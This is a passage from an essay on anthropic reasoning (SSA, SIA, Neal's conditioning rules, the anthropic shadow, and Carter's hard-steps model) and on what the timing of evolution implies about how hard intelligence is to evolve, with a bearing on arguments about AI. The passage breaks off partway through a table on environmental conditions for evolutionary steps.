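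Another is that we see no aliens. If intelligent species were common and inclined to spread, one of them might have settled Earth before humans could evolve, or at least made itself visible. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, models the trade-off. Let $p$ measure how readily planets produce intelligence, $f$ how likely an intelligent species is to spread or signal, and $V$ how much of space and time such a species could have reached us from. The expected number of species that would have interfered with us by now is $fpV$, and the chance that none did is about $e^{-fpV}$. Our existence, undisturbed, then gives each value of $p$ a weight of

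$$p\,e^{-fpV}.$$

The weight rises with $p$, peaks at $p = 1/(fV)$, where the expected number of interfering species is one, and then falls. Interference also weakens what SIA implies about any single evolutionary step. In Neal's illustration, the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular has a prior average of 0.111. Conditioning on our existence raises it to 0.137 if other species can never interfere, to 0.116 with moderate interference, and hardly at all with strong interference. This gives no support to Hard Intelligence, because $10^{-1000}$ is far below the peak for any believable $f$ and $V$.

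There could be both many observers and an empty sky if something stops civilisations after they evolve. Perhaps interstellar travel is impossible, or civilisations nearly always destroy themselves. SIA strongly favours such explanations. Suppose you start by giving them a 0.1% chance, and they imply a million times as many observers like us as the alternative that intelligence is rare. SIA then moves your odds from about 1,000 to 1 against to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Shulman and Bostrom mention Katja Grace's argument that advanced AI ought to be good at crossing interstellar space, so if SIA leads us to think that nothing crosses it, we should be less confident that such AI is possible.

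They think another consequence of SIA may make that argument moot. So far we have assumed that the old, empty galaxy we see is real. According to Bostrom's simulation argument, if computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might create far more simulated people with our experiences than evolution ever produced. SIA turns even a small initial credence that we are simulated into near certainty. It then favours worlds where intelligence evolves often enough for civilisations to claim most of the resources suitable for computing. Beyond that point, easier evolution adds no more observers like us. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. That rate is still high enough to rule out Hard Intelligence, but rerunning evolution on a computer could then require simulating many planets where intelligence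 never evolves.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Many people reject SIA because these conclusions are so strong. Bostrom's example is the *presumptuous philosopher*. Two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and the other about ten. A philosopher who follows SIA considers the first theory a trillion times more likely. Experiments that refute it won't change the philosopher's mind, since the chance that the experimenters were dishonest or incompetent is much greater than one in a trillion. The problem is worse with infinite worlds, because if you give any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises it to 1.

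Neal replies that the example conflates theories that differ in the size of the universe with theories that differ in how densely observers populate it. He thinks SIA gives the right answer about density. To argue for this, he imagines that a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, however hard it is for planets to produce intelligence. The beings in our Sun discover that a nearby planet is inhabited. They did not end up at this star because it had such a planet, so Earth is a random sample for them, and finding people on it is evidence that inhabited planets are common.

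His example is a 1983 theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow ring of the galaxy, covering perhaps a tenth of it. If the star-beings don't know where in the galaxy they are, and initially consider this theory as likely as one with planets everywhere, then after finding humans they should put the odds at 10 to 1 against the ring. Humans who follow SIA reach the same odds. Humans who follow SSA, with planet-dwellers as their reference class, stay at even odds, although they can talk to the star-beings and know everything the star-beings know.

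A follower of SSA can restore agreement by putting both kinds of being in one class. But the answer then depends on how many star-beings there are, which seems irrelevant to where planets form. If there are only a few star-beings, both sides end at even odds, and if they vastly outnumber planet-dwellers, both end at 10 to 1 against the ring.

Neal grants that this does not refute SSA, and that some unease may remain when the factor is a trillion instead of ten. The hypotheses about intelligence differ by a factor of $10^{1000}$, but they are at least hypotheses about density, the kind his story about companions addresses. He has no such story for theories that differ in the size of the universe, and he leaves that question open because he thinks nobody has a sound basis for assigning prior probabilities to them.

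### Who belongs in the reference class

The weak point of SSA is that it doesn't determine which reference class is right. In God's Coin Toss the class was everyone God created. If you had restricted it to people who find themselves in the first ten rooms, learning your room number would have left the probability of heads at 1/2. Neal reports that Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which many statisticians are happy to leave to the individual. Neal replies that a prior, unlike a reference class, at least expresses a belief about the world.

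SSA can be presumptuous too. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. You are more likely to be in that position if a few hundred billion people will ever live than if hundreds of trillions will, so SSA makes early extinction more probable than it would otherwise seem. This is the Doomsday Argument, which some philosophers accept but Neal considers absurd. He also notes that Earth has about $10^{21}$ bacteria for every human. Under SSA, you should divide the odds that bacteria are intelligent by about $10^{21}$, because if they were intelligent, you would probably be one.

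With SIA the class drops out. Let $C$ be the number of observers in the class on some hypothesis, and $D$ the number who have exactly your evidence. SIA multiplies the hypothesis's probability by $C$, and SSA then multiplies it by $D/C$:

$$C \times \frac{D}{C} = D.$$

Any class will do as long as it includes everyone who might have had your evidence.

Neal concludes that one should skip both assumptions and go straight to the evidence. Under his *Full Non-Indexical Conditioning*, you condition on the fact that someone with all your memories exists, and ignore the further, "indexical" fact that this person is you. Say the universe has $N$ sites where life could arise. At each, life arises with probability $\theta$, and observers arise from it with probability $\phi$. Your memories are so detailed that the chance of their belonging to someone at an inhabited site is a tiny number $\epsilon$.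 The probability that someone with your memories exists somewhere is

$$1-(1-\theta\phi\epsilon)^N \approx N\theta\phi\epsilon.$$

This is proportional to $\theta\phi$, so making observers ten times as common makes your existence ten times as likely. The rule agrees with SIA and gives the 99.9% figure that Brewer and colleagues rejected.

The approximation fails in a universe so big that it probably contains your exact duplicate. In an infinite universe, someone with your memories is certain to exist, so the rule gives you no information. Neal estimates that a duplicate becomes likely only if the universe is about $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ times larger than the part we can see, and he advises ignoring infinity for now. Hard Intelligence requires about $10^{1000}$ living planets for intelligence to evolve once, and a far smaller universe than that could hold them. Full Non-Indexical Conditioning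 therefore penalises Hard Intelligence by nearly the whole factor of $10^{1000}$ in a finite universe just big enough to produce intelligence once.

### Putting the random pick back

Neal mentioned an indexical version of his rule but saw no need for it, since it seemed to require that everyone have a mystical personal "essence". Brewer and colleagues later adopted it as *Full Indexical Conditioning* and used it to get their likelihood for the early origin of life. It keeps Neal's condition that someone with your memories exists and adds the condition that a random pick from all observers lands on that person. To explain the random pick, they imagine a professor writing a program that will draw conclusions from its user's memories. The professor can't predict which of the universe's observers will use it, so each is equally likely, though Brewer and colleagues don't think anything literally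 does the picking.

The effect on the mathematics is large. Suppose there are $M$ observers in the universe. The chance that one of them has your memories is $\epsilon M$ (where $\epsilon$ is now the chance for each observer), and the chance that the pick lands on that one is $1/M$. If $M$ is at least 1, the product is

$$\epsilon M \times \frac{1}{M} = \epsilon,$$

and if $M$ is zero, so is the product. Crowded universes get no bonus. Nobody knows $M$, so one averages over its possible values, which gives $\epsilon$ times the probability that $M$ is at least 1. Since $\epsilon$ is the same on every hypothesis, it drops out of the comparison. What remains is the chance that at least one site has observers, which has the same form as the earlier factor $1-(1-p)^N$, with $\theta\phi$ as the chance per site:

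$$1-(1-\theta\phi)^N.$$

If there are a million sites and the chance per site is 1 in 100,000, the likelihood is 0.99995, practically the same as if every site had observers. At one in a million it is 0.63. At one in 100 million it is about 0.01, and below that it shrinks in proportion to the chance per site. With $N$ sites, the likelihood falls substantially only when the chance per site is near or below $1/N$, so our existence is evidence only that the chance is not far below $1/N$. If the universe had only $10^{24}$ sites, our existence would be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence. If it had many more than $10^{1000}$ sites, the odds would not change, as under SSA.

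This version brings back the reference class, since the pick has to be from some group. Brewer and colleagues claim that the choice makes no difference to substantive conclusions once the class is large enough for the question. They argue from Alice, the prisoner who knows only that she was born in Wales. If she counts herself a random pick from the United Kingdom and North America together, her likelihood is the Welsh share of that total, which factorises:

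$$f(\text{Wales} \mid \text{total}) = f(\text{UK} \mid \text{total}) \times f(\text{Wales} \mid \text{UK}).$$

If Alice wants to know what share of the United Kingdom is Welsh, the likelihood is still proportional to that share. The other factor concerns a separate unknown and doesn't affect her conclusion about the share if her beliefs about the two are independent. But a reference class can be too small. If Alice is the only member of hers, she is certain to be picked, and the rule reverts to Neal's.

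For the abundance of life they use the class of conscious observers and say that changing it is unlikely to alter the result. One can test this by widening the class to all living things. Suppose that $K$ planets have life, each with $b$ living things, and that a planet with observers has $m$ of them, a negligible share of $b$. The chance that someone with your memories exists is then $\epsilon K\phi m$. The pick lands on that person with probability $1/(bK)$. The product is $\epsilon\phi m/b$ whenever there is any life at all, and averaging over $K$ gives a likelihood proportional to

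$$\phi\left[1-(1-\theta)^N\right].$$

If the reference class is all living things, our existence is direct evidence about $\phi$, the chance that life leads to observers. For example, the prior on $\phi$ might be log-uniform from $10^{-20}$ to 1, in a universe large enough to contain observers at any of these values. Our existence then raises the probability that $\phi$ exceeds 0.001 from 15% to 99.9%. If the class includes only observers, the probability stays at 15%.

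The claim therefore fails for the question the feasibility argument depends on. Widening our class brings in the share of living things that are observers, which is $\phi$ up to a constant, whereas widening Alice's brought in a separate unknown. SSA has the same problem, since it too multiplies the odds for Non-hard Intelligence by about $10^{1000}$ when the class is all living things.

A defender can say that bacteria don't belong in the class because no bacterium could ask the question or use the professor's program. That is a sensible reason for choosing a particular class, but it has nothing to do with the class's size. It also isn't obvious that only observers can belong. Brewer and colleagues themselves allow reference classes of rocks, and Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this kind of inference applies to any entities subject to uncertain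 selection. Under these rules, an argument about AI depends, strangely, on whether you might have been a bacterium.

### The anthropic shadow

A related dispute concerns the risk of extinction. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that the geological record makes dangerous events look rarer than they are, because nobody lives on the planets where such events ended life. They called the histories we could never observe the *anthropic shadow*. Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk.

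In his example, there is a chance $P$ of a supervolcanic eruption before each generation, and life survives each eruption with a known chance $Q$. Jack, who lives in generation $n$, finds that there have been $k$ eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of his exact record is

$$(PQ)^k(1-P)^{n-k} = Q^k \times P^k(1-P)^{n-k}.$$

The factor $Q^k$ is the same for every value of $P$. The rest is the formula for a coin that has landed heads $k$ times in $n$ tosses. If $n$ is large, Jack should estimate $P$ at about $k/n$, just as he would if eruptions never killed anyone.

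The opposing calculation considers only histories in which life survives. If $P$ is 1/2 and $Q$ is 1/10, eruptions precede only about one generation in eleven in those histories, so the record seems to understate the danger by a factor of 5.5. Thomas accepts this figure but says that it leaves out the evidence from long survival itself, which suggests that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel.

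Thomas argues that Jack can treat his survival as evidence, even though he couldn't have observed anything else. The argument compares him with Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can clearly use Earth's survival as evidence. Once she and Jack have shared every fact about Earth's history, they differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither learns anything about volcanoes from that, so they should agree.

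If the argument also applies to how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, then the likelihood of "intelligence evolved on Earth" is the chance of that happening, and the observation supports easy evolution as strongly as it would for a planet picked at random. Part of the argument applies. Jill plays the same role as Neal's star-beings, and anyone who has all our information, and would exist however hard it was for intelligence to evolve, should agree with us about how hard it is. Thomas is also right that being unable to observe a failure is not in itself a reason to discard a success.

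The difficult step is deciding what Jill should conclude. Thomas has her treat eruptions like coin tosses, although eruptions affect how many people ever exist. An SSA-style reasoner might adjust for that, as the occupant of room 3 did. Thomas argues that people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, and that speculation about the number of observers shouldn't disturb ordinary reasoning about chance. He expects this step to be controversial. For the difficulty of intelligence, the number of observers can differ by a factor of $10^{1000}$ between hypotheses, so this step decides the question. Someone who accepts it reaches the same answer as SIA and is as confident as the presumptuous philosopher.

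Another of his examples is about David, who finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. If he went looking for centenarians, their long lives are little evidence that the diet prolongs life, but if he chose the ten when they were young, their long lives are good evidence that it does. Earth is like a centenarian David went looking for under SSA, with observers as the reference class, but like someone he chose young under SIA. We can't tell from the supervolcano example which comparison is right for the origin of intelligence. Jack can also estimate a rate from a long record of eruptions, whereas we have the outcome of only one planet.

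Shulman and Bostrom advise considering the results of both the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) while the theory remains unsettled. If SIA is right, the dates of evolutionary steps and the abilities of other animals can hardly affect the premise that intelligence is not hard to evolve. If SSA is right and the reference class is intelligent beings, these facts are the main evidence about that premise.

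| Rule | Effect of our existence on the odds for Non-hard over Hard Intelligence | The premise that intelligence is non-hard for evolution |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of evolved intelligent beings | None | Needs other evidence |
| SSA, class of all living things | Multiplies them by about $10^{1000}$ | Practically certain |
| SIA | Multiplies them by about $10^{1000}$, before the limits above | Practically certain, though intelligence may still be fairly rare |
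| Full Non-Indexical Conditioning | As SIA in a finite universe without duplicates; none in an infinite one | As SIA, or needs other evidence |
| Full Indexical Conditioning, class of observers | None if there are many more than $10^{1000}$ sites; strongly favours Non-hard if there are far fewer | Needs other evidence in a vast universe |
| Thomas's argument, if it carries over | Multiplies them by about $10^{1000}$ | Practically certain |

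## What the timing of evolution says about improbable steps

Even someone who follows SSA, with intelligent beings as the reference class, may learn something from when intelligence evolved. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) noted that two seemingly unrelated timescales are oddly close. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. The speed of evolution depends on how complicated living things are, while the lifetime of the Sun depends on how weak gravity is, and nothing obvious links the two.

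Carter compared the time available with the average time evolution would need if a planet stayed habitable for ever. He considered three cases:

- Evolution typically needs much less time than it has. Civilisations should then appear early in the lives of their stars, and ours didn't.
- It typically needs about as much time as it has. This fits the date, but two unrelated quantities would have to match by chance.
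- It typically needs much more. Most planets then never produce a civilisation. On a few, evolution happens to go far faster than usual, but there is no reason for it to go faster still, so a large part of the available time will usually have passed before it succeeds.

He settled on the last case and inferred that civilisations like ours are exceedingly rare. The date fits both that case and the middle one, so it does little to separate them. The prior counts against the middle case. Under a log-uniform prior covering 24 factors of ten, for example, there is only about an 8% chance that the typical time lies within a factor of ten of the time available. People who accept SIA, or who have a biological reason to expect evolution to take a few billion years, could reasonably keep the middle case.

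When Carter presented the argument, W. H. McCrea remarked that evolution almost seemed to have to anticipate a catastrophe. Carter replied that the future cut-off had no influence on our past. If stars never burned out, a few civilisations would still arise as early as ours, but most would come much later. Because stars do burn out, those later civilisations never arise, and the sample contains only the early ones.

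### Random points in a window

Carter then divided the path to civilisation into steps. A *hard step* is a necessary evolutionary event whose expected waiting time is much longer than the habitable window. Suppose $n$ hard steps must happen in order, and step $i$ has a constant chance $\lambda_i$ per year of happening once the previous step is complete. The probability density for step $i$ taking time $t_i$ is then $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t_i}$. Because the window $T$ is much shorter than $1/\lambda_i$, the exponential stays close to 1 throughout, and the density is nearly $\lambda_i$ whether the step takes a thousand years or a billion.

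Multiplying these together gives a density of $\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n$ for every set of durations that fits inside the window. Those sets fill a region of volume $T^n/n!$, which for two steps is the triangle of area $T^2/2$ in Kipping's calculation. The chance of finishing in time is therefore

$$P \approx \lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n\,\frac{T^n}{n!}.$$

The probability of completing $n$ hard steps grows as the $n$th power of the time available. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to complete them all. The same power law would apply to running a simulation of evolution for longer.

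Now consider only the planets that succeed. Every set of durations that fits is equally probable, so the dates of the steps are distributed like $n$ points thrown at random onto a line of length $T$ and then numbered from left to right. The points cut the line into $n+1$ pieces, and by symmetry each piece has the same average length,

$$\frac{T}{n+1}.$$

The last piece is the habitable time left over after the final step. The rates $\lambda_i$ have dropped out altogether.

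That seems wrong at first, because a harder step ought to take longer. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, gave an example that helps. You have one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials with ten numbers each. By a rough calculation you would open all five in about one hour out of ten thousand. These are the average times in those lucky hours:

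| Lock | Usual expected time (hours) | Average when all five open in time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In attempts where every lock opens within the hour, the easy locks take about as long as they always do. The five-dial lock is ten times as hard as the four-dial lock but takes no longer on average in these attempts, because it is about equally likely to open at any moment in the time remaining. Adding a sixth dial would make success ten times rarer but leave the average times almost unchanged.

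Durations in the fossil record are uninformative in the same way. Complex cells seem to have taken longer to appear than life did, but if both steps were hard, the difference is due to chance and doesn't indicate that complex cells were harder to evolve. A long duration is evidence that a step was not easy, but we can't tell from it whether the expected wait was 20 billion years or $10^{20}$ years.

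*great filter hard step math explained intuitively*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some processes may be slow but dependable, as the build-up of oxygen in the air may have been. These processes use up part of the window, and in what remains, each hard step and the time left over at the end have the same average length. The window also has to be the one Earth would have had without humans, because extending or ruining Earth's habitability now doesn't change how long the earlier steps had to occur.

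### How many hard steps

If the hard steps fall at random points in the window, the date humans appeared also limits how many there can have been. The chance that all $n$ of them fall within the first fraction $f$ of the window is $f^n$. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through a window of 5.5 billion years, so the chance that all the steps were finished at least that early is about $0.8^n$.

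| Number of hard steps | Average time left over | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 billion years | 64% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 21% |
| 12 | 0.4 billion years | 7% |
| 20 | 0.26 billion years | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 billion years | 1 in 5 billion |

Seven hard steps are quite compatible with Earth staying habitable for about another billion years. The chance of having that much time left falls below 5% at fourteen steps, and the timing effectively rules out a hundred. It is even weaker evidence against a small number of steps, since evolution would have a 20% chance of finishing as late as it did with only one.

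Carter's first estimate was one or two improbable steps, assuming that Earth would stay habitable for about as long again as it already had. This surprised him because the fossil record had seemed to him to show steady progress, with a new advance such as the placenta every hundred million years or so, which would have suggested dozens of steps. He thought that either the habitable window was shorter than astronomers supposed or many of those advances were unnecessary. He preferred the second explanation, since he saw no obvious reason why an egg-laying animal couldn't have founded a civilisation. His examples of steps that might really be improbable were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

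The window did turn out to be shorter. According to climate models, Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, raised his estimate to between four and eight improbable steps. His best fit was five if everything happened on Earth, or six if life began on Mars. The six were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals, and human civilisation. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, put the number below ten, with a best guess of four.

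Hanson had reached seven to nine hard steps in 1998 by a different route. He read the fossil record as a series of such steps about 0.3 billion years apart, including one that led to the amniote egg, which let animals breed on land. This implied that the remaining habitable time should also be about 0.3 billion years. Later estimates of around a billion years don't refute his count, because with eight steps there is still a 17% chance of having that much time left. In a later post, *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, Hanson considered a study that gave life on Earth another 1.75 to 3.25 billion years, and cut the number of steps to one or two, with none in the last half billion years.

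The dates of particular events add little support. Carter noted that the gaps between the four middle steps on his list, and from the last of them to the present, range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. These gaps are fairly even, but gaps between random points vary widely. With five points, the standard deviation of a gap is about 85% of its average, so many other lists of famous events would have fitted about as well. Biologists also choose the candidate steps from the same record that is used to test them. The candidates have not changed much. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) concentrates on the genetic code and symbolic language, close to the pair Carter suggested in 1983. The estimated number of steps depends mainly on the forecast of when Earth will become uninhabitable.

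A few hard steps could have a very large total improbability. Carter observed that even one hard step could make us unique in the galaxy if its expected waiting time were ten billion times the available window. Hard Intelligence is compatible with these dates if the improbability comes from a few extremely hard steps, but not if it comes from hundreds of moderately hard ones.

### Estimating how hard the steps were

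Carter assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead fixed the number at four and asked how hard each step was: the origin of life, the first cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. In their main calculation, they assumed that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. They also assumed that life had appeared by 3.8 billion years ago, cells with nuclei by 1.8 billion, and sexual reproduction by 1.2 billion.

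Write $\beta_i$ for the expected waiting time of transition $i$. The likelihood of the observed times, given that every transition had to happen before the window closed, is

$$\frac{\prod_i \frac{1}{\beta_i}e^{-t_i/\beta_i}}{P(\text{all } n \text{ transitions within } T)}.$$

This behaves like Brewer's likelihood for the origin of life. It is tiny when any $\beta_i$ is much shorter than the time the step actually took. When all the $\beta_i$ are very long, it levels off, here at $n!/T^n$, the density for random points in the window.

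The weight given to extremely slow transitions therefore depends on the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a log-uniform prior on each waiting time, from $10^{-14}$ billion years (a few minutes, about as fast as bacteria can divide) to $10^{10}$ billion years. They defended the high ceiling by pointing out that a transition might need a particular combination of many features, and that the odds of getting them all would shrink as fast as in Lacki's count of conditions. Language might be such a transition if the ability to nest phrases inside one another required several mutations that were useless separately, but not if language evolved gradually under selection, as the eye did. They acknowledged that linguists and biologists disagree about this.

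Their results are easiest to see as the share of belief that falls on rates giving a planet like Earth better than a 1% chance of completing every transition in time:

| Transitions included | Before the dates | After the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

They also reported large shares for chances below one in $10^{12}$, and even below one in $10^{24}$. A chance below one in $10^{24}$ would probably mean that we are alone in the observable universe.

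These figures seem to contain a mistake. With two transitions and a ceiling of $10^{10}$ billion years on each, the chance of finishing within 5.2 billion years can't be lower than about $10^{-19}$, yet the published table puts 32% of the posterior below $10^{-24}$. The shares given for the prior come out right if the thresholds are powers of $e$ (about 2.718) instead of powers of ten, which would make the table's "1%" about 14%. With a true 1% threshold, roughly 7% of the posterior in the two-transition case lies above the threshold, instead of 2.6%. The main result still holds, since over nine-tenths of the posterior is on chances of success below 1%, but the claims about one in $10^{12}$ and one in $10^{24}$ are much too strong for the stated prior.

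Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also asked what would overturn their conclusion. (The same slip may affect some of these percentages.)

A stricter prior would make intelligent life look more likely. In the model with three transitions, they had to cap each expected waiting time at about 40 billion years to put even a tenth of the posterior probability on intelligent life having a better than 10% chance of evolving. They considered such a cap unreasonably confident. A biologist who thinks each transition has an ordinary, gradual explanation might disagree, and the dates can't settle the question.

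New fossils would have to be remarkable to change these conclusions. Finding complex cells 3 billion years old would still be consistent with an expected wait of more than 1,000 billion years. But evidence that life began within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would show that the origin of life is not extremely rare. If life could have started at any time in the first 900 million years, including immediately, its origin could be either common or rare, but intelligent life would still be rare.

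Finding that any transition happened more than once would be far stronger evidence, just as finding a second origin of life would be. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so it can't have been astronomically improbable. Nobody has found a repeat of any of the four transitions in the model.

They also tried letting the last transitions begin only once there was enough oxygen. This favoured faster rates but did not rule out very slow ones, and other environmental explanations could change the result more. Adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA) reverses the conclusion, as would discovering that Earth will stay habitable far longer than expected.

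Even if intelligent life is as rare as they concluded, the feasibility argument could still hold, because three of their four transitions happened before there were brains. A programmer doesn't have to reinvent the cell nucleus or sex, and intelligence could be easy to evolve from a worm even if worms hardly ever evolve. Watson counted intelligence as a further unlikely step after complex life, which would matter much more for AI, but we can't tell from the model alone which steps were hardest.

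### Why we don't live around a red dwarf

If the chance of success grows as $T^n$, nearly all civilisations should arise on long-lived planets. A typical red dwarf star lasts about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. With two hard steps, a planet orbiting one would be $200^2$, or 40,000, times as likely as Earth to produce a civilisation, if conditions were otherwise equally good. With four steps, the factor is 1.6 billion. Red dwarfs are also very common, yet we orbit a different kind of star.

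Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predicted from this that something must make red dwarf planets more than 10,000 times worse for complex life. Possible causes are flares and the way close-in planets keep one side permanently facing their star. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calculated that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by proposing that expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising.

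Either explanation could be right. If astronomers find that red dwarf planets are habitable, and there is no such deadline, the hard-step model becomes doubtful, at least for anyone who reasons as if they were a random member of all civilisations.

### Whether Earth's odds apply elsewhere

Charles Lineweaver, who helped devise the lottery analogy for the early origin of life, reviewed the 2021 study and raised a different objection. He seemed to accept that humans had a low chance of evolving on Earth, but saw no reason to think that the major transitions in our history happen on other planets at all. Without such a reason, we could infer nothing about intelligent life in general from the odds of completing those transitions here. Hanson answered in a letter, which Inference (2022) published with Lineweaver's response.

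Hanson argued that planets differ in their chance of producing a civilisation, and that Earth should be fairly typical of those that succeed. He illustrated this with a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the chance follows a bell curve. If that curve has standard deviation $\sigma$, the median chance among successful planets is $e^{\sigma^2}$ times the median among all planets, or about 8,000 times for $\sigma = 3$. Earth's odds are therefore probably much better than an ordinary planet's, even if they are poor.

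Hanson also argued from the absence of visible civilisations elsewhere. Suppose a civilisation at our level has at least a one-in-a-million chance of becoming visible across its galaxy within ten million years. We see no such civilisation from any of the roughly 200 billion other stars in our galaxy. Allowing a generous margin for error, Hanson inferred that fewer than one star in 200 had produced a civilisation like ours by ten million years ago. Extending the argument to the nearest hundred thousand galaxies lowers this limit to one in 200,000. These limits don't depend on the fossil dates, but they are far larger than $10^{-1000}$.

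Lineweaver was unpersuaded because he doesn't think "advanced life" is a real category. As Hanson uses the term, it has only one known member and excludes our closest relatives. Lineweaver compared asking how often advanced life evolves to asking how often Asian elephants evolve on other planets. Tens of millions of years of evolution on continents without human ancestors also produced nothing like humans.

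Lineweaver's objection counts against anyone who treats our own path as the only path to intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly answered it by arguing that if some other route were much easier, most intelligent beings would have evolved that way, and we should expect to find that we had too. But the objection doesn't support the view that intelligence evolves easily. If Lineweaver is right, human-like intelligence is an oddity of one lineage, and nothing in evolution pushes towards it. He rejects using the improbability of humans to infer a probability for some wider class, and the feasibility argument also needs a probability for a wider class, though a high one.

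### The last six million years

The period of evolution most relevant to the question about AI is the last 6 million years or so, since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. Could it contain one or more hard steps?

For $n$ random points on a line of length $T$, the chance that a particular gap is shorter than $d$ is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{d}{T}\right)^n \approx \frac{nd}{T},$$

where the approximation holds if $d$ is small. Take the gap before the last hard step. With five steps, a window of 5,500 million years and $d$ equal to 6 million, the chance is $5 \times 6/5{,}500$, or about 0.5%. With ten steps it is about 1%. So it is unlikely that two hard steps happened since the split.

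Hanson concluded that our ancestors passed at most one hard step in the last hundred million years, but with five hard steps, the model gives about a 9% chance that the last two both fell within a period of that length. The chance rises to about 44% for the 600 million years since large animals appeared. The model is therefore compatible with the view that brains involved two hard steps, provided that one of them came well before the apes.

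The short time since the human and chimpanzee lines split counts heavily against theories on which becoming human took a series of improbable breakthroughs. Suppose there were five hard steps, such as language, planning and teaching, and all of them came after the split. If the last came at the present, the chance that the other four fell within the preceding 6 million years of Earth's 4.5 billion is about three in a trillion. As Shulman and Bostrom put it, data of this kind can rule out particular hypotheses on which intelligence is hard to evolve without ruling out the general claim that it is hard to evolve.

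There could still have been one hard step since the split, because the wait for it may have begun long before there were any apes. Perhaps any reasonably brainy land animal could have taken it, and hundreds of millions of years went by before one did. In the slides for his talk, Shulman lists a hard step from chimpanzee-, crow- or octopus-level intelligence to the human level as one possibility. Hanson suggested that the last step may have been a potential for language that arose in mammals but not in birds, and stayed unused until brains were large enough. Several changes can also count as a single step if they are useless until they occur together, and Hanson gives the example of large brains and good hands appearing in the same animal.

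In *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* (2022), the researcher Ege Erdil went further and suggested that the transition from apes to humans happened too quickly to be a hard step at all. (The "evolution anchor" is an estimate of how much computation evolution used.) Hard steps should take about as long on average as the habitable time remaining, which is many hundreds of millions of years, but this transition took only a few million. A comment under the post adds that if the transition had been a hard step, there would have to be around a hundred hard steps in evolution, which is inconsistent with the rest of the record. Erdil said he remained unsure about the argument.

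The calculation measures the wrong interval, though he is right that a hundred hard steps is absurd. In the model, a step's duration runs from the completion of the previous hard step. The split from chimpanzees is when our lineage parted from its nearest surviving relatives, and it need not mark the completion of anything difficult. If the previous hard step was the appearance of large animals, human intelligence took about 600 million years, which is ordinary for a hard step. Even one very short gap would not imply that all the gaps were short, because random points sometimes land close together, although a gap as short as this one would occur only about 0.5% of the time.

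Erdil's argument does have some force against a narrower hypothesis, that human intelligence was a hard step which only an ape could take. Apes have existed for about 25 million years, so if the step became possible only then, the wait was at most 25 million years. With five hard steps, the chance of a wait that short is about 2%. This is evidence against the hypothesis, though someone who started out nearly certain that the last step was both hard and open only to apes could still believe it.

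## Whether human origins waited on luck or on the environment

A step in evolution can come late because it is improbable, or because it was impossible until then. Carter dismissed the second explanation because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason that geologists can easily identify: for most of Earth's history, the air held too little oxygen for a human to breathe.

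Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. On this view, each major step happened once oxygen, temperature and other conditions allowed it, and humans came late because the conditions they need came late. Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model but are offering a testable alternative. They think the evolution of something like humans was more predictable than Carter concluded, but they don't claim that our own species was bound to appear.

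### Five steps and their windows

Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps and took the five candidates listed most often. The origin of life and *Homo sapiens* are on all eight lists. Cells with nuclei are on six, photosynthesis that releases oxygen is on five, and animal bodies are on four. The table gives the condition that might have delayed each step.

| Step | Proposed condition | When Earth met it | Evidence of the step |
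|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Oceans, and an end to sterilising impacts | Between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago | By about 3.7 billion years ago |
| Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis | Seas below about 70°C, or enough land and fresh water | Uncertain | By 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago |
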